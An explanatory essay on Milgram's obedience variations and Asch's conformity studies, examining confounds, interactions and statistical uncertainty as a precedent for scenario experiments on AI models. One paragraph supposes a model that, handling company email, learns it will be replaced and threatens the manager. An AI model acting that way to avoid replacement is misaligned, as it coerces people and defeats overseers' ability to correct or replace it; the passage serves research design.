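# Milgram's obedience variations and situationist psychology as precedent for scenario experiments on AI models

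## Milgram's procedure and what it means to isolate a situational cause

Social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. In most of them, an experimenter told a volunteer to punish another person's mistakes in a memory test with increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the person who seemed to receive them was acting. Milgram wanted to find out how far ordinary people would go, and which features of the situation made them refuse or carry on. To answer the second question, he ran 23 versions of the experiment with 780 participants. In different versions, he moved the victim closer, took the experimenter out of the room, or added other people who obeyed or rebelled.

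Most accounts of Milgram's experiments focus on the finding that nearly two-thirds of participants in the best-known versions continued to the last switch. The variations get less attention. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) examined ten social psychology textbooks and found that nine of Milgram's conditions, as he called his versions, appeared in none of them. Yet the variations are the part relevant to AI research, because researchers now study what makes a model misbehave by writing several versions of a situation and comparing what the model does in each. How good a precedent Milgram set for this method depends on whether a series of variations can identify a cause.

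### A session from start to finish

Milgram advertised in a New Haven newspaper for people of all occupations to take part in a study of memory and learning. He offered $4 for an hour, plus 50 cents carfare. Only 296 people answered, so he also wrote to several thousand residents he found in the telephone book, and about 12 per cent of them replied. He did not recruit Yale undergraduates because they were too much alike and might have heard about the study from each other. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first 40 participants, who were men between 20 and 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers.

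At the laboratory the participant met two men. One was the experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, played by a biology teacher. The other seemed to be a second volunteer but was a confederate, someone who plays a scripted part while posing as a participant. Milgram had trained a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant for this role. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, then had the participant and the confederate draw slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher but believed he could as easily have been the learner.

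The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. Back in the main room, the participant sat at a shock generator with a row of 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels under the switches went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The participant received one real 45-volt shock as a sample.

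The participant's task was to teach the learner word pairs. He read out a list ("blue box", "nice day", "wild duck"), then read the first word of a pair with four candidates for the second, and the learner answered by pressing one of four buttons. The learner's answers followed a fixed schedule, with about three wrong for every one right. After each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and then give a shock one switch higher than the last.

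The sounds the participant heard from the next room depended on the condition. In condition 1 the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent and stopped answering. In condition 2 the participant heard taped protests. The learner grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, demanded at 150 to be let out, and was screaming by 270. At 300 he refused to answer any more questions, and after 330 he fell silent. The experimenter told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer and go on. In condition 5 the learner also mentioned a slight heart condition while the experimenter was strapping him in, and cried out about his heart at 150, 195 and 330 volts.

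Milgram had a technical reason for including the learner's protests. He recalls in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that in pilot studies without them, virtually everyone went to the end of the board. If everyone obeys, a study cannot show whether a change in the situation raises obedience or how people differ. He therefore strengthened the protests until participants stopped at different points. The familiar obedience rate of about 65 per cent resulted from a particular balance of pressures that Milgram had adjusted beforehand, so it is not a fixed measure of human obedience.

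When a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods. The first was "Please continue" or "Please go on", the second was "The experiment requires that you continue", the third was "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." He could use a prod only when the one before it had failed, and he started again from the first each time the participant balked. He also had two special prods. If the participant asked about injury, he replied that there was no permanent tissue damage, and if the participant objected that the learner wanted to stop, he replied that the teacher must go on "whether the learner likes it or not". Gibson (2013), in *‘The last possible resort’*, found on the archive's recordings that the experimenter did not always keep to the script Milgram published.

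The experimenter ended the session if the participant still refused after the fourth prod. Otherwise the shocks went up to 450 volts, and the experimenter ended the session once the participant had pressed the last switch three times. The participant was then interviewed and had a friendly meeting with the unharmed learner. According to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, participants in the first 18 conditions did not learn at this point that the shocks were fake, only that they had been milder than they seemed.

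Milgram recorded the highest switch that each participant pressed, on a scale from 0 to 30. He and most later writers rely on a cruder measure, the obedience rate, which is the share of participants in a condition who gave every shock up to 450 volts. These participants counted as "obedient", and those who stopped earlier counted as "defiant". In condition 1, 26 of 40 participants were obedient, or 65 per cent.

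This yes-or-no score doesn't record when defiant participants stopped or how obedient ones behaved. The 14 defiant men in condition 1 all stopped between 300 and 375 volts, well past the point where Milgram's colleagues had expected people to quit. An unemployed man of about fifty, whom the book calls Fred Prozi, protested repeatedly that the learner might be dead, asked who would take responsibility, and still pressed the last switch. He gets the same score as someone who stayed calm throughout. Haslam and colleagues nevertheless keep the yes-or-no score, because the stopping points are spread so unevenly along the scale that an average voltage is hard to interpret. They use "obedience" only as shorthand for reaching 450 volts, since scholars disagree about whether it is the right name for what participants were doing.

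### Condition numbers

Milgram numbered his conditions from 1 to 24 in the order he ran them. Number 21 was a survey in which people predicted the results, which leaves 23 experiments. The 1974 book reports only 18 of these and renumbers many, so "Experiment 8" in the book and condition 8 in Milgram's papers at Yale are different studies. The numbers here and below are from the Yale papers. Numbers 1 to 6, 15 and 16 are the same in both, and the table lists eight that differ.

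| What was distinctive | Archive | 1974 book |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 18 | 7 |
| Participants are women | 20 | 8 |
| Learner agrees to take part only if he can leave on request | 8 | 9 |
| Session takes place in an office building in Bridgeport | 23 | 10 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 14 | 11 |
| Learner asks for more shocks and experimenter forbids them | 10 | 12 |
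| A supposed fellow participant proposes raising the shocks | 22 | 13 |
| Experimenter takes the learner's place | 12 | 14 |

### What situationism claims

Milgram also asked people who had not taken part to predict the outcome. Fourteen Yale psychology students estimated, on average, that 1.2% of Americans would go to the end, and a group of psychiatrists estimated about one in a thousand. All 110 people who predicted their own behaviour expected to stop before the end. Milgram thought they had all assumed that people are decent and that their values, rather than the laboratory setting, would determine what they did.

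Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain much of the behaviour that observers credit to character. Gridley and Jenkins, in *Academic Context*, place Milgram's book in the situationist school. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* describes this principle as one of the main guiding ideas of contemporary social psychology.

Situationism draws its support from differences in behaviour between Milgram's conditions. The 65 per cent obedience rate in condition 1 is not enough by itself, because the 26 men out of 40 who obeyed could have been cruel people whom the experiment merely gave an opportunity. Condition 14 counts against that explanation. Milgram used the same sort of people, the same machine and the same victim, but let participants choose the shock level themselves, and only one man in 40 went to 450 volts. Situationism also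 has to allow for differences between people in the same condition, since 14 men in condition 1 defied the experimenter.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) agrees that the studies show situational influence, but objects to drawing a settled and gloomy verdict on human nature from them. One can accept every comparison between conditions and still reject that verdict.

### Factors, confounds and interactions

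Milgram wrote that an experiment differs from a demonstration because the experimenter can go on to alter the conditions that produced an effect and so learn its causes. A *factor* is a feature of the situation that the experimenter varies, such as whether the authority is in the room or on the telephone, or whether the victim is next door or within reach. The *baseline* is the condition against which the others are compared. Haslam and colleagues use condition 2, in which the victim's voice comes through the wall, although Milgram made the protests of condition 5 his standard for later work. In a *one-factor-at-a-time* design, each further condition changes one factor from the baseline and keeps everything else the same. If the obedience rate then changes by more than chance would explain, that factor is the likely cause.

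This inference fails if there is a *confound*, a second difference between the two conditions that could itself explain the result. In condition 10, the learner insisted on further shocks and the experimenter forbade them, and all 20 participants stopped. Both the experimenter's order and the learner's wishes had changed. Milgram conceded that "too much has been changed" to identify the exact cause.

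Each condition used different people, so differences between the groups could confound the comparison. Milgram gave every condition the same mix: 40 per cent manual workers, 40 per cent in white-collar jobs, sales or business, and 20 per cent professionals, with fixed proportions of men in their twenties, thirties and forties. He ran the conditions one after another over some nine months, so he had to rely on this matching to make the groups comparable, where many other experiments assign people to conditions at random.

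Even a series without confounds can mislead, and an invented case shows how. Suppose that a manager tells employees to put a false date on a contract. The manager is either in the room or on the telephone, and a colleague either keeps quiet or objects. The groups are large enough for chance not to matter, and these are the shares of employees who comply:

| | Colleague keeps quiet | Colleague objects |
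|---|---|---|
| Manager in the room | 60% | 55% |
| Manager on the telephone | 55% | 10% |

A researcher who changes one factor at a time starts from the top left cell. Moving the manager to the telephone lowers compliance by 5 points, and having the colleague object instead also lowers it by 5. The researcher would conclude that neither factor matters much, and would expect the two together to bring compliance down to about 50 per cent. The true figure is 10 per cent, but the one-factor-at-a-time series never tests that combination. Moving the manager to the telephone lowers compliance by 45 points when the colleague objects, compared with 5 when the colleague keeps quiet. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is 40 points, the difference between the two effects.

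A *factorial*, or crossed, design includes all four cells, so it can measure the interaction. But the number of cells multiplies with every new factor. Haslam and colleagues counted 14 properties on which Milgram's conditions differ, 13 with two levels and one with four. Crossing them all would take 32,768 conditions, though many of the combinations would make no sense. At 40 people each, that is about 1.3 million participants, more than anyone could have run in New Haven. Changing one factor at a time took far fewer conditions, but it limited what Milgram could conclude. He wrote that he learned the importance of each factor from his slight variations. At best, a series of single changes shows how important each factor is while all the others stay at their baseline levels.

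A scenario factor experiment on an AI model follows the same plan, with text in place of a laboratory. The researcher writes a situation, for example one in which the model handles a company's email and learns that a manager intends to replace it. Other versions vary chosen factors, such as whether the replacement is certain or whether anyone will read the model's messages. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the researcher runs each version many times and compares how often the model misbehaves, say by threatening the manager. As in Milgram's experiments, the researcher changes one feature, holds the rest of the situation fixed, and attributes the difference in rates to that feature. Confounds are a problem here too, since a sentence that removes the manager from the office may also make the story less believable. Crossing the factors is far easier than with human participants,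 because a fresh run normally carries no memory of earlier ones. The researcher can therefore test a single model on every combination of factors, and can add runs without recruiting anyone.

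## Group size, unanimity and private answers in Asch's conformity experiments

In the early 1950s Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, ran a series of conformity experiments. They followed much the same plan as Milgram's later series but had fewer of its difficulties. A student said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several other students had all picked the same wrong line. In further versions Asch changed the size of the opposing group, gave the student an ally, or let him write his answer down. Every judgment had a correct answer, so Asch could count mistakes and compare them with the number people make when no group misleads them. Milgram had no such standard, because no shock level was objectively correct.

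### The task and the control group

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, put one participant in a classroom with a group of confederates, usually six to nine. The participant sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else answer before his own turn. The experimenter showed one card with a single line and another with three, and each person called out the number of the line that matched. On six of the 18 trials the confederates answered correctly, and on the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Asch told the confederates to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers.

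For a control group, 37 students from a comparable college wrote down their judgments without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical trials, and the group's error rate was 0.7 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent among the 123 participants who faced a majority. Poor eyesight or difficult lines cannot explain a gap of that size. A small confound is that the control students wrote their answers while the others spoke in front of a group. But when the confederates answered correctly, the 123 participants, still speaking aloud, made only three errors in 738 judgments, so speaking in public did not by itself make them misjudge lines.

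Few participants erred at close to the average rate of 36.8 per cent. Twenty-nine of the 123 made no errors, and 35 made eight or more of a possible twelve, including six who were wrong every time. Asch stressed that most answers were correct despite the pressure, and he took this as evidence that the lines had more influence than the majority.

### The number of opponents

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) varied the number of opponents from one to 15 to test whether the size of the majority mattered.

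| Opponents | Errors on critical trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

A single person who contradicts the participant has almost no effect, so disagreement alone does not produce the errors. The pressure also does not grow in proportion to the number of opponents, because nearly all of the increase comes between one opponent and three. Asch had to test several group sizes to see this. Group size would have seemed to matter a great deal if he had compared only one opponent with 15, and hardly at all if he had compared only four with 15.

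The exact shape of the curve is less certain than it looks in the table. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that Asch's publications are inconsistent about how many confederates he used. The largest group has 16 members in the first report, from 1951, and "10–15" in a reprint a year later. A well-known 1968 experiment by Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley found that conformity kept rising as the majority grew from two to seven. But the boys all faced an even number of opponents and the girls an odd number, so sex and group size varied together.

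Bond then combined 125 experiments that used Asch's line task and found that the effect of group size depended on how participants answered. When they sat with the group and answered aloud, larger majorities were associated with somewhat more conformity. When they sat with the group but answered privately, his model implies that larger majorities were associated with less. In experiments where participants answered privately from separate booths, conformity rose with the size of the majority. Asch's curve may therefore not hold outside the setup he used. The evidence is limited, though, because only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers, and the comparison is between studies that may have differed in other ways too.

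### An ally, a mistaken ally and one who leaves

When the participant had a partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. The partner also reduced the majority by one, but the experiments that varied group size show that adding or removing one opponent makes no difference in a group that large. The fall must therefore come from the break in unanimity.

A truthful partner both disagrees with the majority and gives the correct answer. Asch separated the two by telling a confederate to disagree with the majority but also answer wrongly. When this dissenter chose the worst line, participants' errors dropped to 9 per cent, about as low as with a truthful partner. A dissenter can therefore reduce conformity even when he is wrong, and perhaps even when he seems unable to judge the lines. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment by Allen and Levine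 in which conformity fell although the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained that he could not see the lines well.

When the mistaken dissenter chose the wrong line closer to the correct length, the majority's effect fell by only about a third. Asch's experiment cannot establish that extreme dissent reduces conformity more than moderate dissent does, because each card had only two wrong lines. If the dissenter chose the worse one, the majority had to choose the better one, so Asch could not change how wrong the dissenter was without also changing how wrong the majority was.

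Asch was able to separate the effect of losing a partner from the effect of being deserted by one. In one version the partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 participants stayed completely independent. The partner then joined the majority, and errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had a partner. Asch suspected that participants were reacting to the desertion as well as to the loss of support, so he repeated the experiment with a partner who left the room after six trials, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Participants were just as alone afterwards, but their errors rose less, so being alone against the majority accounted for only part of the rise in the first version.

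### Private answers and two kinds of influence

People might give the majority's answer because they have come to believe it, or because they don't want to contradict the group openly. To test this, Asch had the participant arrive late, and the experimenter asked him to write his answers while the confederates answered aloud. The 14 participants in this version made errors on 12.5 per cent of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate, and none of them followed the majority when it chose the worst-matching line. Much of the conformity in the main experiment therefore seems to have depended on having to answer aloud.

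The remaining errors are harder to interpret because the answers were not really private. All but one participant assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's. Arriving late also set them apart from the group, which could have weakened its influence on them even if they had answered aloud.

In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named the two explanations in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. *Informational influence* means accepting what other people say as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* means conforming to what other people expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually operate together. To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard had some students answer face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights on a panel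 that supposedly showed the answers of three fellow participants.

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, removing the audience made little difference. With the lines in view, students averaged 3.00 errors in twelve critical trials when they answered face to face and 2.77 when they answered behind partitions. When the experimenter took the lines away before anyone answered, the averages were 4.08 and 3.15. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people use others' judgments as evidence even under little social pressure.

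Another of their conditions shows how easily normative influence returns. They told students behind partitions that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Average errors with the lines in view doubled, from 2.77 to 5.60, even though each mistake hurt the group's chances. Concern for accuracy alone would not explain this. Seven of the 15 students mentioned, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the others, and nobody in the comparison condition did. Commitment reduced errors, with students who wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before seeing or hearing the others' making only about one error in twelve.

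Writing answers down cut errors by about two-thirds in Asch's experiment, while Deutsch and Gerard's partitions cut them by less than a tenth when the lines were in view. The two experiments made answers private in different ways. Asch's latecomer wrote on a sheet that the group never saw. Deutsch and Gerard's students believed that their answers lit up on everyone's panel, and many did not realise that the others could not tell whose answer it was. Neither experiment removed normative influence completely, so neither measures exactly how much conformity is informational.

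### Crossing two factors

In Asch's main experiment the length of the lines and the size of the majority's error both changed from trial to trial, and he could not tell which of them mattered. He therefore ran a factorial version. It combined four standard lengths with three sizes of error, in both directions, and each of 18 participants judged all 24 combinations. These are the error rates for the shortest and longest standards:

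| | Majority wrong by ¼ inch | ½ inch | ¾ inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch standard | 41.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 9-inch standard | 66.7% | 50.0% | 27.8% |

People went along more readily with small errors than with large ones. The length of the standard line changed the rate of conformity by 25 points when the majority was only slightly wrong, but by less than 3 points when it was wrong by three-quarters of an inch. A series that varied length only at the largest error would have shown almost no effect of length. Each figure rests on 36 judgments, so the size of this interaction is uncertain.

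Asch could use such a design because a judgment takes seconds and one person can make dozens, whereas Milgram got a single session out of each participant. But twelve answers from one student are far from being twelve independent observations, because Asch's participants tended to stick to whatever they did first. When he lengthened the series to 36 critical trials, nobody who had resisted for the first eight gave in later.

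### Replications across countries and decades

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, collected 133 experiments with Asch's line task, 97 from the United States and the rest from 16 other countries, with a total of 4,627 participants. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the goals of their group. Milgram had already found a difference between countries in a 1961 study, in which Norwegian students conformed more than French ones.

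Researchers cannot assign participants to a country or a decade, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than Asch's own. The experiments also differed in the size of the majority, the share of women and the lines they used. Bond and Smith adjusted for such differences statistically, modelling the effect of group size as a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. They criticized earlier writers for explaining each new result by the politics of the day, as when one team suggested that the Falklands war had made British students more cohesive. Chance alone can produce sizeable differences. For one of Asch's early results, Bond and Smith calculated a margin of error of 10 percentage points in either direction.

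A recent replication falls well within that margin. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people, each in a group with five confederates. They found an error rate of 33 per cent in the standard version and 25 per cent among participants randomly chosen to have money attached to their judgments. When political statements replaced the lines, 38 per cent of answers conformed. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another successful replication from 2019, in which participants in Bosnia and Herzegovina followed the majority on 35.4 per cent of critical trials.

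The new element here is payment for correct answers, which removed about a quarter of the errors. If people conformed only because a wrong answer had no consequences, paying them should have ended the conformity. The test was mild, since the two researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) that the sums were small and the participants were students.

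### Why people went along

Asch's comparisons show which conditions raise or lower conformity much better than they show why. An ally who dissents, for example, makes the majority weaker evidence about the lines and also makes it less embarrassing to disagree, so the drop in conformity could come from either or both.

Asch interviewed every participant afterwards and heard several reasons for the same wrong answers. Some participants had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some believed that their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Others said they had gone along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Psychologists call the cues behind this last reason *demand characteristics*. They suggest what the experimenter expects, and participants may then try to provide it. Asch's experimenter took care to look impartial, but Asch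 admitted that participants sometimes watched him for a reaction.

The interviews cannot establish how common each reason was, because participants judged their own behaviour poorly. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so. Participants who had a truthful partner spoke of him warmly and said he had given them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had stayed independent.

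## Milgram's variants as single-change comparisons

Milgram needed another 20 or 40 participants for every new version of his experiment. The table gives the counts for all 23 versions, which Haslam and colleagues checked against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Condition 2 is the baseline, and each of the other rows lists the main feature Milgram changed.

| No. | Feature changed | Participants | Gave 450 volts |
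|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| 2 | Baseline: learner's protests come through the wall | 40 | 25 (62.5%) |
| 3 | Learner sits in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| 4 | Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 5 | Learner mentions a heart condition | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| 6 | As 5, with different actors | 40 | 20 (50%) |
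| 7 | Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| 8 | Learner takes part only if he can leave on request | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| 9 | Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 40 | 29 (72.5%) |
| 10 | Experimenter forbids more shocks, learner asks for them | 20 | 0 |
| 11 | Three teachers each propose a shock level and the lowest counts | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |
| 12 | Experimenter takes the learner's place, an ordinary man gives the orders | 20 | 0 |
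| 13 | A fellow teacher presses the switches | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
| 14 | Participant chooses the shock level | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| 15 | Two experimenters disagree | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 16 | Two experimenters, one of whom becomes the learner | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 17 | Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow teacher in charge | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 18 | Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
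| 19 | Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |
| 20 | Participants are women | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| 22 | Experimenter leaves, a fellow teacher proposes raising the shocks | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 23 | As 5, in an office building in Bridgeport | 40 | 19 (47.5%) |
| 24 | Learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 3 (15%) |

In conditions 10 and 12 the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop, so everyone who stopped was obeying him. Condition 15 had two parts. Milgram reports the part in which nobody continued to the end. That part ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues use the other one, in which four people continued to the end.

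Across Milgram's variants, excluding conditions 10 and 12, 43.6 per cent of participants gave every shock, so most disobeyed, as The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* points out. But this average depends on which variants he ran. The book chapter *The Obedience Experiments* makes the same point about the conditions in his 1974 book, since he chose them to make obedience more or less likely.

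### How far results move by chance

The familiar obedience rate looks very stable across conditions 1, 2, 5 and 20. Milgram changed the learner's protests, the laboratory and the sex of the participants across these conditions, and each time 25 or 26 people out of 40 went to the end. Agreement this close is partly luck, because even if the true rate were 64 per cent in every condition, counts from groups of 40 would typically vary by about three people in either direction.

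Conditions 5 and 6 are a better guide to how much the results can change when no intended factor does. Milgram added a second pair of actors to get through the sessions faster, so the comparison was accidental. The first pair had a dry, hard experimenter and a soft, harmless victim. The second had a mild experimenter and a victim who looked as if he could hold his own in a fight. The number of people who obeyed fell from 26 to 20, a drop of 15 percentage points.

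Milgram concluded that changing the actors had little effect. Obedience did fall, as one would expect if people side with the more forceful person, so the actors may have mattered. The fall could also be due to chance, since two groups of 40 with the same true rate would differ by six or more people about one time in five.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For two groups with obedience rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

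(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Obedience was 15 points lower in condition 6 than in condition 5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ± 21 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. The change of actors could have had any effect from raising obedience by 6 points to lowering it by 36. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 65 to 50 per cent, Milgram would have needed about 170 people in each group, which is more than two-fifths of his 780 participants for one comparison.

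The next table applies the formula to the main authority and peer conditions, comparing each with condition 5, which Milgram used as his standard. The intervals are rough where very few people obeyed.

| Condition | Difference from condition 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14, free choice of shock | −62.5 points | −78 to −47 |
| 7, peers rebel | −55 | −72 to −38 |
| 15, experimenters disagree | −45 | −68 to −22 |
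| 22, peer proposes the shocks | −45 | −68 to −22 |
| 18, orders by telephone | −42.5 | −62 to −23 |
| 19, recorded instructions | −27.5 | −49 to −6 |
| 9, peers urge obedience | +7.5 | −13 to +28 |

Using condition 2 instead would hardly alter these figures, because its count differs by only one person. Condition 5 differed from condition 2 in two ways, however. Milgram added the learner's heart condition and moved from a laboratory with rugs and drapes to a plain basement with steam pipes along the ceiling. He thought either change might lower obedience, but the rate barely changed. Neither seems to have mattered much, unless one raised obedience and hid the effect of the other.

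### Changing the authority

Condition 18 changed two things at once, although it looks like a single change. The experimenter gave the initial instructions, then left the laboratory and continued by telephone, so participants were no longer supervised and no longer had to defy him face to face. The number of obedient participants fell from 26 to nine. Several participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him on the telephone that they were raising the level. The yes-or-no score counts them as defiant, although they never refused an order. Milgram could have separated the two effects by having the experimenter watch through a window while he spoke by telephone, but none of the 23 conditions did this.

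In some sessions the experimenter came back after a participant had refused his telephone orders, and Milgram reports that the experimenter could often get the person to resume. This supports the main comparison because the same person refused at a distance and then gave in face to face, which differences between groups cannot explain.

Condition 19 replaced the telephone orders with recorded instructions, and 15 people obeyed. Haslam and colleagues see no significant difference in procedure between conditions 18 and 19. Yet the number of people who obeyed differs by six, the same difference as between conditions 5 and 6.

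Condition 14, in which participants chose the shock level themselves, is probably the closest Milgram came to a genuine control group, according to *The Obedience Experiments*. The average shock was 3.6 on the 30-step scale, or about 54 volts, and 28 of the 40 participants never went above the level at which the learner first grunted. But the change also let participants spare the learner while doing everything the experimenter asked, whereas in the other conditions they could spare him only by refusing. The comparison therefore shows that the orders made a very large difference, but not how much of it came from the awkwardness of refusing.

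In condition 15, two experimenters of similar age, height and dress gave the instructions together until the learner's protest at 150 volts. One then told the participant to stop and the other told him to go on. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped immediately, one had already stopped, and one stopped after one more shock. The presence of a second experimenter does not explain this, because 65 per cent of participants obeyed in condition 16, which also had two. But the disagreement gave participants both an order to stop and a reason to doubt the order to continue, and Milgram never tested an experimenter who only voiced doubts.

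### Changing the peers

Condition 7 put the participant in a team of three teachers, two of them confederates. At 150 volts one confederate refused to continue and sat down in another part of the room, and after 210 volts the other did the same. The experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone, and only four of 40 reached the end. Milgram called this the most effective of his variations in undermining the experimenter, although in his own results nobody reached the end when two experimenters disagreed.

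Working in a team does not by itself explain the fall in obedience. Condition 9 also had three teachers, but there the two confederates urged the participant to obey, and 29 of 40 did. The remaining explanation is the rebellion, and Milgram lists seven ways it could have worked. Among them, the rebels gave participants the idea of refusing, showed them that nothing bad happened to people who refused, and stayed in the room as a disapproving audience. After testing the effect of a truthful ally, Asch had tested an ally who gave wrong answers and one who left. Milgram ran no further version with rebels, so his results cannot show which of the seven mattered.

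Peers who urged obedience seem to have had much less influence than peers who rebelled. But the comparison is uneven, because 26 of 40 people already obeyed without urging, which left only the 14 most resistant to persuade. Condition 11 left more room for peers to increase obedience, because only one of 40 people who chose the shock level alone went to 450 volts. In this condition, three teachers each proposed a shock, and the lowest proposal was used. The two confederates always went first and kept raising theirs. The participant could keep the shocks mild by proposing a low one, yet seven of 40 went to 450 volts. The interval for the difference runs from 2 to 28 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but may be small.

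### Changing several things at once

Milgram used Condition 22 to test whether orders still work when they come from someone without authority. The experimenter left without saying which shocks to use, and a confederate posing as another participant proposed going up one step after every mistake. The confederate kept arguing for this throughout, but only four of 20 participants went to the end. Milgram took this as evidence that orders lose their force when they do not come from an authority.

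This condition differs from the baseline in at least three ways. An ordinary man is speaking, the experimenter is out of the room, and the experimenter has not ordered anyone to raise the shocks. Milgram also admitted that the staging was awkward and made the situation less believable. Haslam and colleagues think the missing order probably explains the low rate. The experimenter's absence may also explain it, since it was enough to lower obedience to 22.5 per cent in condition 18, where he still gave the orders himself.

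Condition 17 is the most useful comparison. The experimenter also left in this condition, but he first gave the confederate authority to choose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 participants obeyed the confederate to the end. The gap between the two conditions is 35 percentage points, with an interval from 7 to 63. People will apparently obey someone who looks like another participant if the experimenter has put him in charge. This fits Milgram's view that people obey an order because of the authority behind it, and contradicts the simple claim that people don't obey their peers.

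Milgram then extended condition 22 by having the confederate offer to give the shocks himself when a participant refused. Of the 16 people who faced this, five physically stopped him or tried to disconnect the machine. One lifted him out of his chair and threw him into a corner. Milgram contrasts this with the politeness participants showed the experimenter even when they defied him. But these 16 were a selected group, since they had all just refused to continue, and Milgram had no matching group who watched an experimenter take over the switches.

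The Conversation's article, which Haslam and his co-authors wrote, says that making systematic sense of the variations did not interest Milgram. His book goes some way towards it, though. It breaks the situation down into who gives the orders, who receives the shocks and whether each of them is an authority. Four conditions roughly fill the resulting grid:

| | Ordinary person gets the shocks | Experimenter gets the shocks |
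|---|---|---|
| Experimenter gives the orders | 26 of 40 (condition 5) | 13 of 20 (condition 16) |
| Ordinary man gives the orders | 4 of 20 (condition 22) | 0 of 20 (condition 12) |

When an experimenter gave the orders, obedience was the same whether the man asking to be released from the chair was an accountant or another experimenter. When an ordinary man gave the orders, obedience was 20 percentage points lower with the experimenter in the chair, but that is a difference of only four people. If the true rates in these two conditions were equal, a split this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The conditions also differed in another way, because the experimenter had left the laboratory in condition 22 but was present in condition 12, calling for the shocks to stop.

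### Bridgeport

Interviews had suggested to Milgram that people trusted the experiment because it took place at Yale. For condition 23 he therefore rented offices in a run-down commercial building in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and invented a firm called Research Associates of Bridgeport. He recruited people by mail, paid them the same amount and kept the same mix of ages and occupations. Nineteen of the 40 participants obeyed.

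The result depends on which condition Bridgeport is compared with, and that condition should have the same actors. Milgram writes that he used "identical personnel", which is ambiguous because he had two teams. But one Bridgeport participant referred to the experimenter as Mr. Williams, and John Williams was the experimenter in the first team, so condition 5 is the closest match. The difference is 65 − 47.5 = 17.5 points. The formula gives a margin of 21.4 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 4.

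Bridgeport's rate is only 2.5 points lower than condition 6's, with an interval from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 19. Moving the experiment out of Yale thus produced about the same fall as changing the actors at Yale. Haslam and colleagues object that writers usually present the Bridgeport result as evidence that a prestigious setting increases obedience. Milgram himself, however, reported that the rate was not significantly lower, and suggested that people may judge one laboratory to be as competent as another. The data do not show that prestige is irrelevant either, because they are also compatible with a fall of 30 points.

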